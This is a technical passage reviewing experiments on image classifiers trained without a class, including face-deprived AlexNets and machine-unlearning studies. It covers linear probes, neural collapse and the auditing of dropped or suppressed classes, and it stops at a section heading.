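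The scores support the shared-features explanation insofar as features learned from other objects proved usable for faces. But the new classifiers were powerful and trained on plenty of data. Unlike a linear probe, each had a hidden layer, with about 177 million weights connecting it to the frozen features, and the one that identified people was trained on 33,250 photographs of faces. A classifier of that size might do well with features that have no particular connection to faces. Running the same test on an untrained AlexNet would show how much of the 86.5% depended on learned features.

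### What had changed inside

The clearest difference was in selectivity, meaning how much more strongly part of a network responds to one category than to others. For each of the 256 channels, Xu and colleagues calculated the average response to each of the 205 categories. They called a channel face-selective if faces produced the strongest response and the runner-up was significantly weaker. If $\bar r_c$ is the channel's average response to category $c$, its selectivity ratio is

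$$\frac{\bar r_{\text{face}}}{\max_{c \neq \text{face}} \bar r_c}$$

The normal network had four face-selective channels, which responded on average 3.63 times as strongly to faces as to anything else. The face-deprived network had two, with an average ratio of 1.29. The ratios ranged from 1.43 to 6.66 in the normal network and from 1.22 to 1.36 in the face-deprived one, so the ranges did not overlap.

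The ratio considers only the runner-up, so the team also calculated a measure that takes in every category, called lifetime sparseness:

$$S = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i^2}$$

Here $r_i$ is the response to category $i$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $n$ is the number of categories. A channel that responded equally to everything would score 1, and one that responded only to faces would score $1/205$, or about 0.005. The face channels averaged 0.25 in the normal network and 0.71 in the face-deprived one, so the face-deprived network's channels also responded to many other categories.

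Xu and colleagues trained five more face-deprived AlexNets and found one or two face-selective channels in each, all less selective than those of the normal network. They take this as evidence that such channels reliably emerge without faces. But one or two is close to what an unremarkable category would get, since with 256 channels and 205 categories, the average category produces the strongest response in 1.25 channels. Some of those channels would fail the significance test, so it would help to know how many pass it for other categories, such as teapots or bicycles.

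The networks also responded differently to upside-down faces. People find faces much harder to recognise upside down than most other objects, and psychologists treat this inversion effect as a sign that the brain processes faces in a special way. Xu and colleagues showed both networks 20 faces, both upright and inverted, and measured the response of the two most face-selective channels. The response was clearly stronger for upright faces in the normal network, but did not differ significantly between orientations in the face-deprived network. Twenty faces is a small sample, but the difference between the networks was itself significant ($p = 0.012$).

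Finally, the team compared faces with bowling pins, a category missing from both networks' training. They described each photograph by its average activation in each of the 256 channels and measured the correlation between every two photographs. After a standard rescaling, correlations between faces were 0.16 higher in the normal network than in the face-deprived one, while correlations between bowling pins were only 0.005 higher. Correlations between faces and bowling pins were 0.07 higher in the face-deprived network. The face-deprived network therefore represented faces more like other objects than the normal network did.

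Training a network without faces left a trace, but detecting it required photographs of faces and a normal network for comparison. The choice of measure also mattered, because a tester who judged the networks by how well they told people apart would have misidentified which one had been trained without faces.

### How much of the difference comes from faces

Xu and colleagues removed 48% of ImageNet's training images, far more than removing the faces should require. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) searched the dataset for human faces and found at least one in 17% of the images. Dropping whole categories explains only part of the gap. After screening, the 264 dropped categories had at most 639 images each, or about 169,000 in all, so screening must have removed at least 450,000 images, 35% of the training set.

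Other primates, cartoons and artwork account for some of the excess, and false detections may account for more. In Yang and colleagues' project, a commercial face detector mistakenly marked 20 human faces in 50 photographs of Bernese mountain dogs. If the software that Xu and colleagues used made similar mistakes, their training set also lost many photographs of animals.

Even perfect screening would have removed more than faces, because photographs with faces also show other things. Yang and colleagues found faces in 59% of the photographs of clothing and 48% of those of musical instruments, but in fewer than 2% of those of birds. A network trained without faces was therefore also trained on fewer pictures of clothing and instruments. The bowling pins are the best evidence that the faces themselves mattered, since a general loss of training data should have affected the pins too. They do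 less to rule out an effect from the loss of clothes, hair and hands, which a network might use to represent people.

Another weakness is that Xu and colleagues used a single ready-made AlexNet from PyTorch, a widely used software library, as their normal network. Their very small $p$-values mostly come from comparing many photographs in the same two networks, so they are evidence that those two networks differ, not that networks trained with and without faces generally do. Treating each network as one observation gives a much weaker result. The normal AlexNet was more selective than all six face-deprived ones, but it would have ranked first one time in seven even if faces made no difference. A better comparison would have used several normal networks, trained in the same way as the face-deprived ones and on the same number of images and categories.

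Faces also weren't strictly a dropped class, because ImageNet has no label for them. Only three of its 1,000 categories are people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. In the normal network's training images, faces appeared in the background or as part of something else. A network trained to label faces would probably have differed more from the face-deprived one.

Yang and colleagues ran a better-controlled version of the experiment, though their aim was to protect the privacy of the people in ImageNet. They kept every image but blurred the faces or covered them with grey boxes, then trained each architecture three times on each version of the dataset. Accuracy hardly changed. ResNet-50's fell from 75.5% to 75.0% with blurred faces and 74.9% with covered ones.

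Yang and colleagues then trained the networks further on 5,000 portraits of celebrities, to recognise attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. AlexNet scored 55.5 out of 100 after ordinary training, 50.7 after training on blurred faces and 52.5 after training on covered ones. A small network called ShuffleNet also lost a few points, but the other six architectures showed no clear loss. AlexNet may therefore show the absence of faces more than most networks do, and all of Xu and colleagues' selectivity figures come from it. The further training complicates the comparison because it let the networks change their features, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned about faces at that stage.

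### Selectivity before any training

Xu and colleagues think that their network assembled its face-selective channels from features of other objects, but random weights may be enough to produce face selectivity. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) examined untrained AlexNets. They counted single units, each of which is one position in one channel's grid. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer of each network responded significantly more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs or scrambled faces. These units also responded less to inverted faces than to upright ones.

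A few face-selective channels in a face-deprived network are weak evidence that training on other objects taught it anything useful for faces. The inversion effect is more puzzling, because the random networks showed it but the trained, face-deprived network did not. Training on other objects may have erased an accidental preference for upright faces, although the two teams measured the effect differently.

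Baek and colleagues also followed selectivity through training. Their index compares a unit's average responses to faces and to everything else, relative to how much the responses vary:

$$\text{FSI} = \frac{\bar R_{\text{face}} - \bar R_{\text{nonface}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{face}} + \sigma^2_{\text{nonface}})/2}}$$

A unit has a face-selectivity index of 1 if its average response to faces is one standard deviation higher than to other images. Compared with untrained networks, the index was lower in networks trained on 500 ImageNet categories chosen to contain no recognisable faces. It was also lower in networks trained on ordinary ImageNet, and rose only when the training set included an extra category of labelled faces. The fall was, if anything, larger after training on ordinary ImageNet (effect size 0.82) than on the face-free categories (0.68), on a scale where 1 means complete separation.

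Low selectivity for faces is hard to interpret on its own, because a network can lose that selectivity even while training on thousands of faces if no label requires it to recognise one. The number of face-selective units was more informative. Baek and colleagues' analysis included 2,452 from the networks trained without faces and 3,561 from those trained on ordinary ImageNet, a difference in the same direction as Xu and colleagues' result. But the set without faces also had fewer categories, so again the difference could be due to either change.

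### A later test without animals

*Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct later test. Its first experiment relies on the doubtful assumption that the ImageNet networks supplied with PyTorch had never seen a human face. Xu and colleagues had used networks from the same library as examples of networks that had seen faces.

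Their second experiment avoids this problem and also addresses the animal faces that Xu and colleagues left in. Eight research assistants removed the people from Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories. Zhao and colleagues trained five architectures on the result, and again on a version without animals. They then froze every layer except the last, which they trained to tell faces from objects. Removing the animals lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, so dog and cat faces don't seem to explain why the features work for human faces.

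Four of the five architectures recognised upright faces better than inverted ones, which appears to contradict Xu and colleagues. The results probably differ because the two teams tested their networks at different stages. Zhao and colleagues first trained the last layer on 12,880 face photographs, presumably most of them upright, and that layer alone could have learned the preference. Xu and colleagues measured the channels directly, before any classifier had learned from faces. Zhao and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that activity in a network with no training on faces is not necessarily face processing, just as activity in a visual neuron during a sound is not necessarily hearing. This is a reasonable argument about brains, but training a network on the missing category before testing it could remove evidence of the gap in its original training.

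When Zhao and colleagues showed the networks ordinary objects from another collection, those trained on Caltech-256 without people or animals labelled between 24% and 41% as faces, compared with 5% to 7% for those trained on ImageNet. The missing faces might explain these errors, but so might weaker features, because Caltech-256 is much smaller and less varied than ImageNet. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it included no network trained on Caltech-256 with the people left in.

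## Classifiers retrained without a class, and what their features still separate

Xu and colleagues trained networks without faces to answer a question about the brain. Researchers in machine unlearning train dropped-class models to compare their methods with. A network retrained without the deleted images can't have been influenced by them, but retraining is slow and expensive. Most unlearning research is therefore about ways to alter the existing network instead, though anyone who wants to check the result still has to retrain a network for comparison.

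Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, asked whether altered networks had lost a class or had only stopped returning its label. They ran the same tests on the features of the altered networks and of retrained networks. The sets of classes they list add up to 35 retrained networks, compared with Denain and Steinhardt's three.

### Training a probe on the missing class

Gao and colleagues used three collections of small photographs, training a ResNet-18 on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, each with 500 training images and 50 test images. They first left out classes one at a time, covering all ten in CIFAR-10 and five in each of the other datasets. They then left out groups of three classes from CIFAR-10, ten from CIFAR-100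 and twenty from Tiny-ImageNet, using five different groups for each dataset.

Every retrained network scored 0.00% on its missing classes. The researchers then froze the features and trained a linear probe on the full dataset, including the labelled images of the missing classes. In CIFAR-10, for example, the probe learned from 5,000 labelled photographs of airplanes, using the features of a network trained without any. The probe chose among all the classes, so guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet.

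They also ran a simpler test called nearest class centre. It averages the features $f(x)$ of each class's images to get a centre $\mu_k$, then gives a test image the label of the closest centre:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\min_k \lVert f(x) - \mu_k \rVert$$

This test has no weights to adjust, so it classifies images of a missing class correctly only if they already cluster together, away from the centres of the other classes.

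The table gives Gao and colleagues' average accuracies, in percent, for the original and retrained networks on the classes dropped before retraining.

| Dataset and number of missing classes | Probe, original | Probe, retrained | Nearest centre, original | Nearest centre, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one | 94.02 | 77.35 | 93.99 | 47.06 |
| CIFAR-10, three | 94.00 | 67.33 | 93.92 | 37.07 |
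| CIFAR-100, one | 75.00 | 85.20 | 75.00 | 70.40 |
| CIFAR-100, ten | 75.90 | 60.94 | 75.68 | 43.18 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, one | 60.80 | 46.40 | 60.00 | 71.20 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, twenty | 66.08 | 30.36 | 65.00 | 44.30 |

Linear probes on the retrained networks' features did far better than guessing in every case, which supports the shared-features explanation. This is stronger evidence than the face experiments gave, because a linear probe has no hidden layer in which to build new features. A probe on an untrained network would still be a useful control.

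Still, the features were usually worse than those of a network trained on the class. The probe's accuracy was at least 14 points lower in five of the six comparisons. For single classes in CIFAR-10, the gap averaged over all ten classes was 16.7 points, about nine times its standard error. Leaving out a class therefore leaves a trace in the features, at least when the class makes up a tenth of the training data.

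The single-class figures for the other two datasets are much noisier. Each is an average over five classes, and a class has only 100 test images in CIFAR-100 and 50 in Tiny-ImageNet, where one image changes a class's score by two points. In Tiny-ImageNet, the retrained networks' probe scores had a standard deviation of 16.88 points across the five classes. The gaps between the original and retrained scores, 14.4 points in Tiny-ImageNet and 10.2 points in CIFAR-100, are in opposite directions. Each gap is about 1.7 times its standard error if the two scores are treated as independent, so either could be due to chance.

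The 85.20% in CIFAR-100 is still odd, because it suggests that a network separates a class better if it has never seen it. Part of the explanation may be that accuracy on a class ignores false alarms, so a probe that assigns a label too often will score well on that class. On the 99 classes that the network had trained on, the probe scored 74.09%, while the network's own output layer scored 76.01%. That difference is about 190 test images, and the probe probably gave some of them the label of the missing class, which has only 100 test images of its own.

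The same thing may have happened with nearest centres on Tiny-ImageNet, where the retrained networks scored 71.20% on a missing class and the original ones 60.00%. Accuracy on the other classes was nearly three points lower with nearest centres than with the output layer, a difference of almost 300 images, while the missing class had only 50 test images. On the same features, the retrained networks score 14 points below the original ones with the probe but 11 points above them with nearest centres.

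### Where images of a missing class end up

In the original networks, the two tests agree to within about a point, and both agree closely with the output layer. Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, explains this agreement. If training continues until a classifier makes almost no errors on its training images, the features of each class gather tightly around their centre. The centres move as far apart as possible, and each class's row of weights in the output layer comes to point in the same direction as its centre. Choosing the nearest centre then gives the same label as choosing the highest logit.

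The arrangement of the centres is simple. After subtracting the overall average, let $v_i$ be the direction of class $i$'s centre, scaled to length one. With $C$ classes, every two directions satisfy

$$v_i \cdot v_j = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

In a fully collapsed network, three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves that removing one corner and projecting the others along its direction leaves a regular figure with one fewer corner, so a tetrahedron becomes a triangle. A fully collapsed network trained without one class should therefore arrange the remaining classes just as regularly, with no corner for the missing one.

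A network trained without cats still computes features for photographs of cats. If it responds to a cat much as it would to a dog, the cat's features will lie close to the dogs' centre. If it responds partly as it would to a dog and partly as it would to a deer or a frog, they will lie between those classes' centres. The first case would explain why the nearest-centre method did so badly on CIFAR-10 (47.06%). A probe can do better because it can learn to use any small differences that remain between cats and dogs.

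A probe may not need any feature suited to the missing class to label images that lie between the corners. Suppose the remaining classes have collapsed completely, and the probe uses their directions $v_i$ as weights and gives the missing class a constant score of 0.5. A dog image at the dogs' corner scores 1 for "dog" and 0.5 for the missing class, so the probe labels it correctly. An image at the centre of the figure scores 0 for every familiar class and 0.5 for the missing one, so it gets the missing label. The probe assigns the missing label whenever every familiar class scores below 0.5, which is enough when only one class is missing.

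*Source-Free Class Relearning* contains an experiment that fits this idea, although its purpose was to find out whether altered networks could recover a deleted class without any images. The procedure works on the output layer alone:

1. Draw random lists of numbers and treat them as if they were features of photographs.
2. Pass them through the output layer, and for each remaining class keep those that it assigns to the class with the highest and the lowest confidence.
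3. Leave the labels of the high-confidence lists alone and relabel the low-confidence ones as the missing class.
4. Retrain the output layer on these invented examples, then test the network on real photographs.

The paper used retrained networks as a control. With CIFAR-100, their accuracy on a class they had never seen rose from 0% to an average of 46.70%, without any photographs of that class. The average was 32.72% with CIFAR-10 and 39.40% with Tiny-ImageNet. The invented examples contained no information about the missing class, so the new label must have worked at least partly as a label for images that fit no familiar class well. The paper reports that networks did assign real images of a deleted class to other classes with unusually low confidence.

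Such a label causes many false alarms. In CIFAR-100, the procedure recovered about 47 of the 100 test images of the missing class, but accuracy on the other classes fell from 80.19% to 72.57%, or about 750 fewer images classified correctly. If most of these received the new label, only about one in seventeen images with that label would belong to the missing class. Another method, which starts from five real photographs of the class, recovered about 40 images and misclassified about 170 more from the other classes. Gao and colleagues' probe, which used different networks and 500 labelled photographs, recovered 85 and misclassified about 190 more. In these figures, the labelled photographs mainly reduced the false alarms.

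A high probe score for a single missing class is hard to interpret, because part of it may come from the network's poor fit to unfamiliar images in general.

### Leaving out related classes together

In all three datasets, the gap between the original and retrained networks was larger for groups of classes than for single classes. In CIFAR-10 it was 16.7 points for single classes and 26.7 for groups, and in Tiny-ImageNet it was 14.4 and 35.7. In CIFAR-100, the retrained networks were 10.2 points ahead for single classes but 15.0 points behind for groups.

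The natural explanation is that a network can learn the features of a missing class from related classes. Each group of ten CIFAR-100 classes combined two broad categories, such as all five kinds of tree and all five kinds of flower. A network trained without poppies can still learn about petals from roses and tulips, but one trained without any flowers is less likely to.

But leaving out a group of classes, related or not, also removes more of the training data than leaving out one class, and it gives the probe a harder task. The probe can identify a single missing class by recognizing that an image fits none of the trained classes, but with a group it must also tell the missing classes apart, such as poppies from roses. In CIFAR-10 the groups were mostly unrelated (one consisted of frogs, horses and ships), yet accuracy on the missing classes still fell from 77.35% to 67.33%. Leaving out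 ten unrelated classes from CIFAR-100 would show how much of the effect comes from the classes being related.

An older experiment comes close to that comparison, on a much larger scale. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) divided ImageNet at random into two halves, A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images. They trained an eight-layer network on each half, then copied the first $n$ layers of the A network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. If this combined network was as accurate as the one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general enough to work for 500 classes they had never been trained on. With $n = 7$, only the output layer is trained on B, so the test is a linear probe for 500 missing classes.

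Yosinski and colleagues also ran a control that later probe studies often lack. They copied the first $n$ layers from the B network, froze them and trained new upper layers on B again. The copied layers have the right features for the task, so any loss of accuracy must come from splitting the network and retraining its upper layers. Accuracy fell when the split was in the middle of the network, especially after the fourth or fifth layer. They concluded that neighbouring layers had adapted to each other in ways that new upper layers could not relearn. The loss almost disappeared when the split was near the top, which is reassuring for probes like Gao and colleagues', since they use the last layer before the output.

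The first two layers transferred from A to B almost perfectly, the third lost a little, and layers four to seven lost more. In layers three to five, most of the loss came from separating layers that had been trained together. In layers six and seven, most of it came from features that had become specialised for A's classes. Features that serve every class are therefore mainly in the lower layers, and a missing class should leave more of a trace in the higher ones.

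When ImageNet's classes are divided in half at random, almost every class has similar classes in the other half. For example, each half gets six or seven of the 13 members of the cat family on average, and many of the features a network learns from lions and tabbies are also useful for recognising leopards. Yosinski and colleagues therefore also tried separating the 551 classes of man-made things from the 449 classes of natural things. Features transferred less well across this division than across the random ones. Both kinds of division remove about half the classes, so the extra drop in performance is better evidence that similar classes matter than the comparison between single classes and groups. Features from the distant half could still work better than random features.

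Other transfer experiments give less direct evidence. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, studied how the number of images, the number of classes and the balance between them affect what a network learns from ImageNet. They judged the features by training the networks further on object detection, action recognition and scene recognition. Further training can change the features, so success on these tasks shows that the features are a good starting point, but not that they could already separate the new categories.

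*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) has the same limitation. It reports that networks pretrained on ImageNet beat networks trained from random weights in 189 of 192 comparisons, but the advantage was unexpectedly small on a collection of cars and one of aircraft. ImageNet has 12,455 training images of cars, more than the car collection itself, so a shortage of car images doesn't explain the result. But ImageNet sorts its cars into only 10 broad classes, such as sports car, while the collection has 196 classes defined by make, model and year. Telling the 10 classes apart requires few of the details that separate one year's model from the next. So the features available for a missing class depend on both what the remaining photographs show and which distinctions their labels require.

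### Never trained, or trained and then suppressed

A classifier that never labels anything as a backpack may have trained without backpacks, or someone may have suppressed the class after training. A probe might distinguish the two cases, since a suppressed network once had features for backpacks and might still have them.

Suppression can leave the features entirely unchanged. Gao and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to the output layer alone, which typically reduced accuracy on a deleted CIFAR-10 class to zero while keeping about 93% or 94% on the others. They also worked out what happens under neural collapse if one trains the output layer to increase the loss on a class $k$ and holds the features still. The row of weights for that class ends up pointing directly away from the class's own centre:

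$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

Every photograph of the class then gets a very low score for its true label, although its features are unchanged. A new output layer would completely restore the classifier's ability to recognize the class.

Most unlearning methods alter the features as well. Random-label training randomly assigns the deleted images to other classes and briefly trains the network on them. SalUn does much the same but changes only the weights that matter most for the deleted class. NegGrad+ raises the loss on the deleted images and lowers it on the rest. SCRUB trains the network to match the original network's outputs on the remaining images and to differ from them on the deleted ones. UNSIR trains the network on specially made noise to worsen its performance on the deleted class, then restores its performance on the other classes.

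The table shows probe accuracy on the deleted classes after each method, again in percent and from Gao and colleagues. It omits two methods after which the network could often still label many of the deleted images correctly.

| Network | CIFAR-10, one | CIFAR-100, one | Tiny-ImageNet, one | CIFAR-10, three | CIFAR-100, ten | Tiny-ImageNet, twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 77.35 | 85.20 | 46.40 | 67.33 | 60.94 | 30.36 |
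| Random-label | 92.49 | 79.00 | 58.00 | 90.25 | 72.08 | 57.82 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 77.80 | 55.60 | 89.63 | 72.66 | 56.52 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 72.40 | 56.00 | 78.23 | 66.92 | 56.90 |
| UNSIR | 85.29 | 73.60 | 61.20 | 70.59 | 67.64 | 61.10 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 67.20 | 58.00 | 73.91 | 62.32 | 54.68 |

As expected, the probe scores 92.49% after random-label training on CIFAR-10, close to the original network's 94.02% and far above the retrained network's 77.35%. On single classes in CIFAR-100, however, it scores 79.00%, below the retrained network. The suppressed networks beat the retrained one in only 8 of the 15 single-class comparisons, about what chance would give.

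For groups of classes, the suppressed networks scored higher than the retrained ones in all 15 comparisons, by margins from 1.4 points (NegGrad+ on CIFAR-100) to 30.7 (UNSIR on Tiny-ImageNet). The comparisons aren't independent, since the five methods in each column share the same retrained networks, but the pattern is much clearer than for single classes. A network needs to have seen poppies and roses to tell them apart well, and brief suppression doesn't remove that ability. An auditor who suspected that several related classes were missing could therefore learn something from a probe, but would need to know how a retrained network scores on the same classes. The only sure way to find out is to train one.

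Some suppressed networks score lower than a network that never saw the class. NegGrad+, for example, scored 67.09% on CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues treat a lower score as better unlearning and propose a method that lowers it much further. The method fixes each row of the output layer to the centre of its class, so the network can't stop predicting a class without changing its features. Combined with UNSIR, it reduced probe accuracy on a deleted CIFAR-10 class to 31.16%, while accuracy on the other classes was still 91.63%.

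Whether this counts as success depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to make a capability hard to restore should prefer 31% to 77%. By the usual standard of unlearning, 31% is a failure, because a network never trained on the images would separate them much better. An auditor who found that a network's features were unusually bad for airplanes but normal for everything else would also have reason to think that someone had removed airplanes on purpose.

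Le and colleagues' method of scoring unlearning raises the same problem. They define successful unlearning as producing features distributed like those of a retrained network, and they estimate the similarity with centred kernel alignment:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}$$

The rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the features that two networks compute for the same images. $XX^\top$ contains the similarity between the first network's features for each pair of images. The measure compares these similarities across the two networks, so it doesn't require matching units. When no retrained network is available, Le and colleagues compare the altered network with the original and give it a higher score for differing on the deleted images. But a network can become less like the original without becoming more like a retrained one, and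 the substitute score doesn't distinguish these cases.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* criticises probes on other grounds. A probe learns from labelled images of the deleted class, so it may build a new boundary for the class even where little of the old structure remains. The paper argues that recovery from invented examples is better evidence that the structure was still there, and it summarises the result in a relearning score:

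$$\text{RS} = \frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}$$

$R_f$ is the gain in accuracy on the deleted class, and $R_r$ is one minus the loss on the others. A high score proves little by itself, because a network that had never seen the class scored 0.69 on the highest-scoring of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The paper therefore subtracts the score of a network retrained without the same class, and takes a positive difference as evidence that something remains from earlier training.

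Subtracting the retrained score is a sensible correction, but the paper's main table reports only the largest difference across ten classes, which will usually be positive even if a method has no effect on average. For example, simple fine-tuning on the remaining CIFAR-10 classes had a largest difference of +0.18, although on average the procedure recovered slightly less of the deleted class after fine-tuning (31.98%) than from retrained networks (32.72%). Comparing two networks retrained with different seeds would show how large a difference chance can produce. The conclusion is still safe for Bad Teacher and DELETE. After these methods, the procedure restored accuracy on the deleted CIFAR-10 class to an average of 96.24% and 95.19%, so they had left the features of the class almost intact.

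With five or ten classes missing from CIFAR-100, the procedure recovered nothing from the retrained networks. This fits the "none of the above" explanation, since low confidence can't indicate which missing class an image belongs to. But the procedure also recovered nothing from networks that SCRUB had altered, and the paper describes its version for several classes as more fragile.

Earlier training can also affect how well a network does on its current task. In one version of Yosinski and colleagues' experiment, the layers copied from the A network were free to change while the network trained on B. These networks were 1.6 percentage points more accurate on B than networks trained only on B. Extra training time doesn't explain the gain, because networks that trained on B twice gained almost nothing. The benefit of training on A's 500 classes lasted through 450,000 further steps, although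 the network no longer had outputs for any of those classes. An auditor would struggle to use this effect, because a 1.6-point difference is only noticeable next to carefully matched controls.

A network that starts from pretrained weights may already have trained on the class that retraining leaves out. Gao and colleagues repeated their tests with a vision transformer, another kind of image classifier, that had been pretrained on ImageNet. The retrained version started from those weights and trained further on everything except the missing classes. Its features scored 97.71% on a missing CIFAR-10 class, compared with 98.17% for the network trained on all ten, and 81.44% on twenty missing classes of Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 85.68%. These gaps are much smaller than in the earlier tests, probably because the network had already trained on the missing classes during pretraining. Tiny-ImageNet,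 for example, takes its classes from ImageNet.

### The shape of the missing class's features

Probes measure whether features can separate a class, but a separable class can still have unusual features. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares the features of deleted and remaining images in an original network and in one retrained without the deleted classes. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which features vary most.

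In the original network, variation among the deleted images was spread over the leading directions in much the same way as variation among the remaining images. In the retrained network, variation among the deleted images was concentrated in fewer directions. Fang and colleagues suggest that a network develops directions for the differences it has to learn, and has none for differences peculiar to a class it never sees. For example, a network trained without cats might represent how furry a cat is, but not what distinguishes a tabby from a Siamese.

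They also measured how well the remaining classes' main directions describe an image. If the columns of $U$ are those directions and $\bar z$ is the image's list of features after subtracting the average, the error is

$$e = \lVert UU^\top \bar z - \bar z\rVert$$

The first term is the best approximation of the features that the main directions allow. In the original network, the approximation errors for deleted and remaining images were very similar. In the retrained network, the main directions described the deleted images much less well, so their errors were clearly larger.

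The retrained network had trained on the remaining images themselves, so the difference might separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, whatever their class. Fang and colleagues partly answer this objection with a test in which they removed individual images from many classes and found a weaker separation. They limit their claim to whole classes. A comparison with new photographs of the remaining classes would settle the question.

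Unlike a probe, this test doesn't need labelled photographs of the missing class, because the error above can be calculated for any photograph. An auditor could collect a large set of unlabelled photographs and look at those with the largest errors. The directions in $U$ have to come from images of classes that the network did train on. The set has to include some photographs of the missing class, but the auditor doesn't need to know in advance which ones they are.

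## What a classifier's outputs show about a class it never saw

Fang and colleagues' test works on unlabelled photographs, but it requires access to the network's features. An auditor of a commercial system can often only submit photographs and read the labels it returns, perhaps with a probability for each. How much the auditor can learn from these depends on whether the network still has an output for the missing class. If it does, that output should hardly ever have the highest score, so the auditor can look for a label that the network almost never returns. If it doesn't, the only evidence is how the network responds to photographs that belong to none of its labels.

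### An output with no examples

As the first section explained, no training photograph ever raises the logit of a class without examples. The gradient shows why the logit should also stay low on photographs the network never sees. With respect to the output row $w_k$ of class $k$, it is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log\sigma_y)}{\partial w_k} = \big(\sigma_k - 1[y=k]\big)\,f(x)$$

where $1[y=k]$ equals 1 if the photograph belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. The bracket is negative only for photographs of class $k$, so if there are none, every step moves the row away from the features of the current photograph. With learning rate $\eta$, one step on photograph $x$ changes the logit of class $k$ for any other photograph $x'$ by

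$$\Delta \ell_k(x') = -\eta\,\sigma_k(x)\; f(x)\cdot f(x')$$

A ResNet sets negative activations to zero before it averages them, so its features are never negative and neither is $f(x)\cdot f(x')$. Each training step therefore lowers the missing class's logit or leaves it unchanged for every possible photograph, including the photographs of backpacks left out of training.

The derivation treats the earlier layers as fixed, but real training changes them too. The push also weakens as the logit falls, because it is proportional to $\sigma_k$. Most training includes weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and so pulls a negative row back towards zero. The logit should settle at some low level, but only experiments can show whether it is low enough.

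A network trained without a class seems almost never to predict it. In *Deep Unlearning*, Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023) retrained two kinds of network with one class left out at a time, for ten CIFAR-10 classes and ten CIFAR-100 classes, and accuracy on the missing class was always zero. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also report zero in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, including for two vision transformers. Zero accuracy is informative only if the network kept an output for the missing class. Zhou and colleagues imply that theirs did, because they write that a retrained network's probability for the missing class approaches zero, but the results they cite for that claim are accuracies rather than probabilities. Photographs of the missing class are presumably the most likely to raise its output, so a network that never gives them that label should hardly ever give it to other images. This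 is an inference, and a published count of predictions would be better evidence.

Research on unbalanced datasets supports the same conclusion. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) analyses a simplified network in which only the output layer and the features just below it can vary. The analysis predicts that when some classes have far fewer examples than others, the output rows of the rare classes draw together until the network can't tell those classes apart. Experiments confirmed this effect, called minority collapse, which limits accuracy on the rare classes.

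A dropped class is more extreme than a rare one, but something similar should happen if several classes are missing. Suppose a network has outputs for backpacks and academic gowns but was trained on examples of neither. Each training photograph pushes the weights for both outputs in the same direction, with a stronger push for the output with the higher logit. Weight decay gradually erases their initial random difference. The two outputs should end up with nearly the same logit on any photograph, so an auditor who can read all the probabilities could look for labels whose probabilities rise and fall together. This is again a derivation, and the test would not help if only one class were missing.

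### Counting the labels a network uses

Counting predictions requires no labelled photographs. The auditor sends in a large, varied collection and looks for labels the network never predicts. If the collection is balanced and the network uses its 1,000 labels about equally often, 10,000 photographs give each label ten predictions on average. The probability that a given label goes unused by chance is then about $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 labels goes unused by chance is under 5%.

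The collection doesn't have to include the missing class. A normal network with 76% accuracy makes about 12,000 errors on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 12 wrong uses of each label on average. So even if the auditor forgot to include backpacks, a normal network would be expected to mistake about a dozen other things for backpacks. A model trained without the backpack class should make no such mistakes.

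In practice, networks make some mistakes more often than others. A label that a normal network assigns by mistake only three times on average would go unused about 5% of the time, and there may be many such labels among 1,000. The auditor can run reference models on the same photographs to see how often normal networks use each label. If twelve normal networks each use a label between five and twenty times and the suspect network never does, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

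Once the auditor knows which label is unused, a reference model can also help find the photographs of the dropped class, because the auditor can inspect those to which a normal network gives that label. If backpacks are an average class, one normal network would pick out 76% of the backpacks and about 12 of the 49,950 other photographs, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.88. Denain and Steinhardt's best AUROC for a dropped class was 0.81, but they were testing visualisations and had no reason to use labels in this way. An auditor who can count predictions has little need for heatmaps to find a dropped class if the classifier still has an output for it.

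An auditor can't tell from a zero count of predictions why a network never returns a label. Kodge and colleagues point out that someone could make a network seem to have forgotten a class by giving that class's output a large negative constant, or by adding a rule that replaces the label whenever the network returns it. To distinguish these changes from a class that was never in the training data, the auditor has to look at which labels the network gives that class's examples instead.

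### Where the missing class's images go

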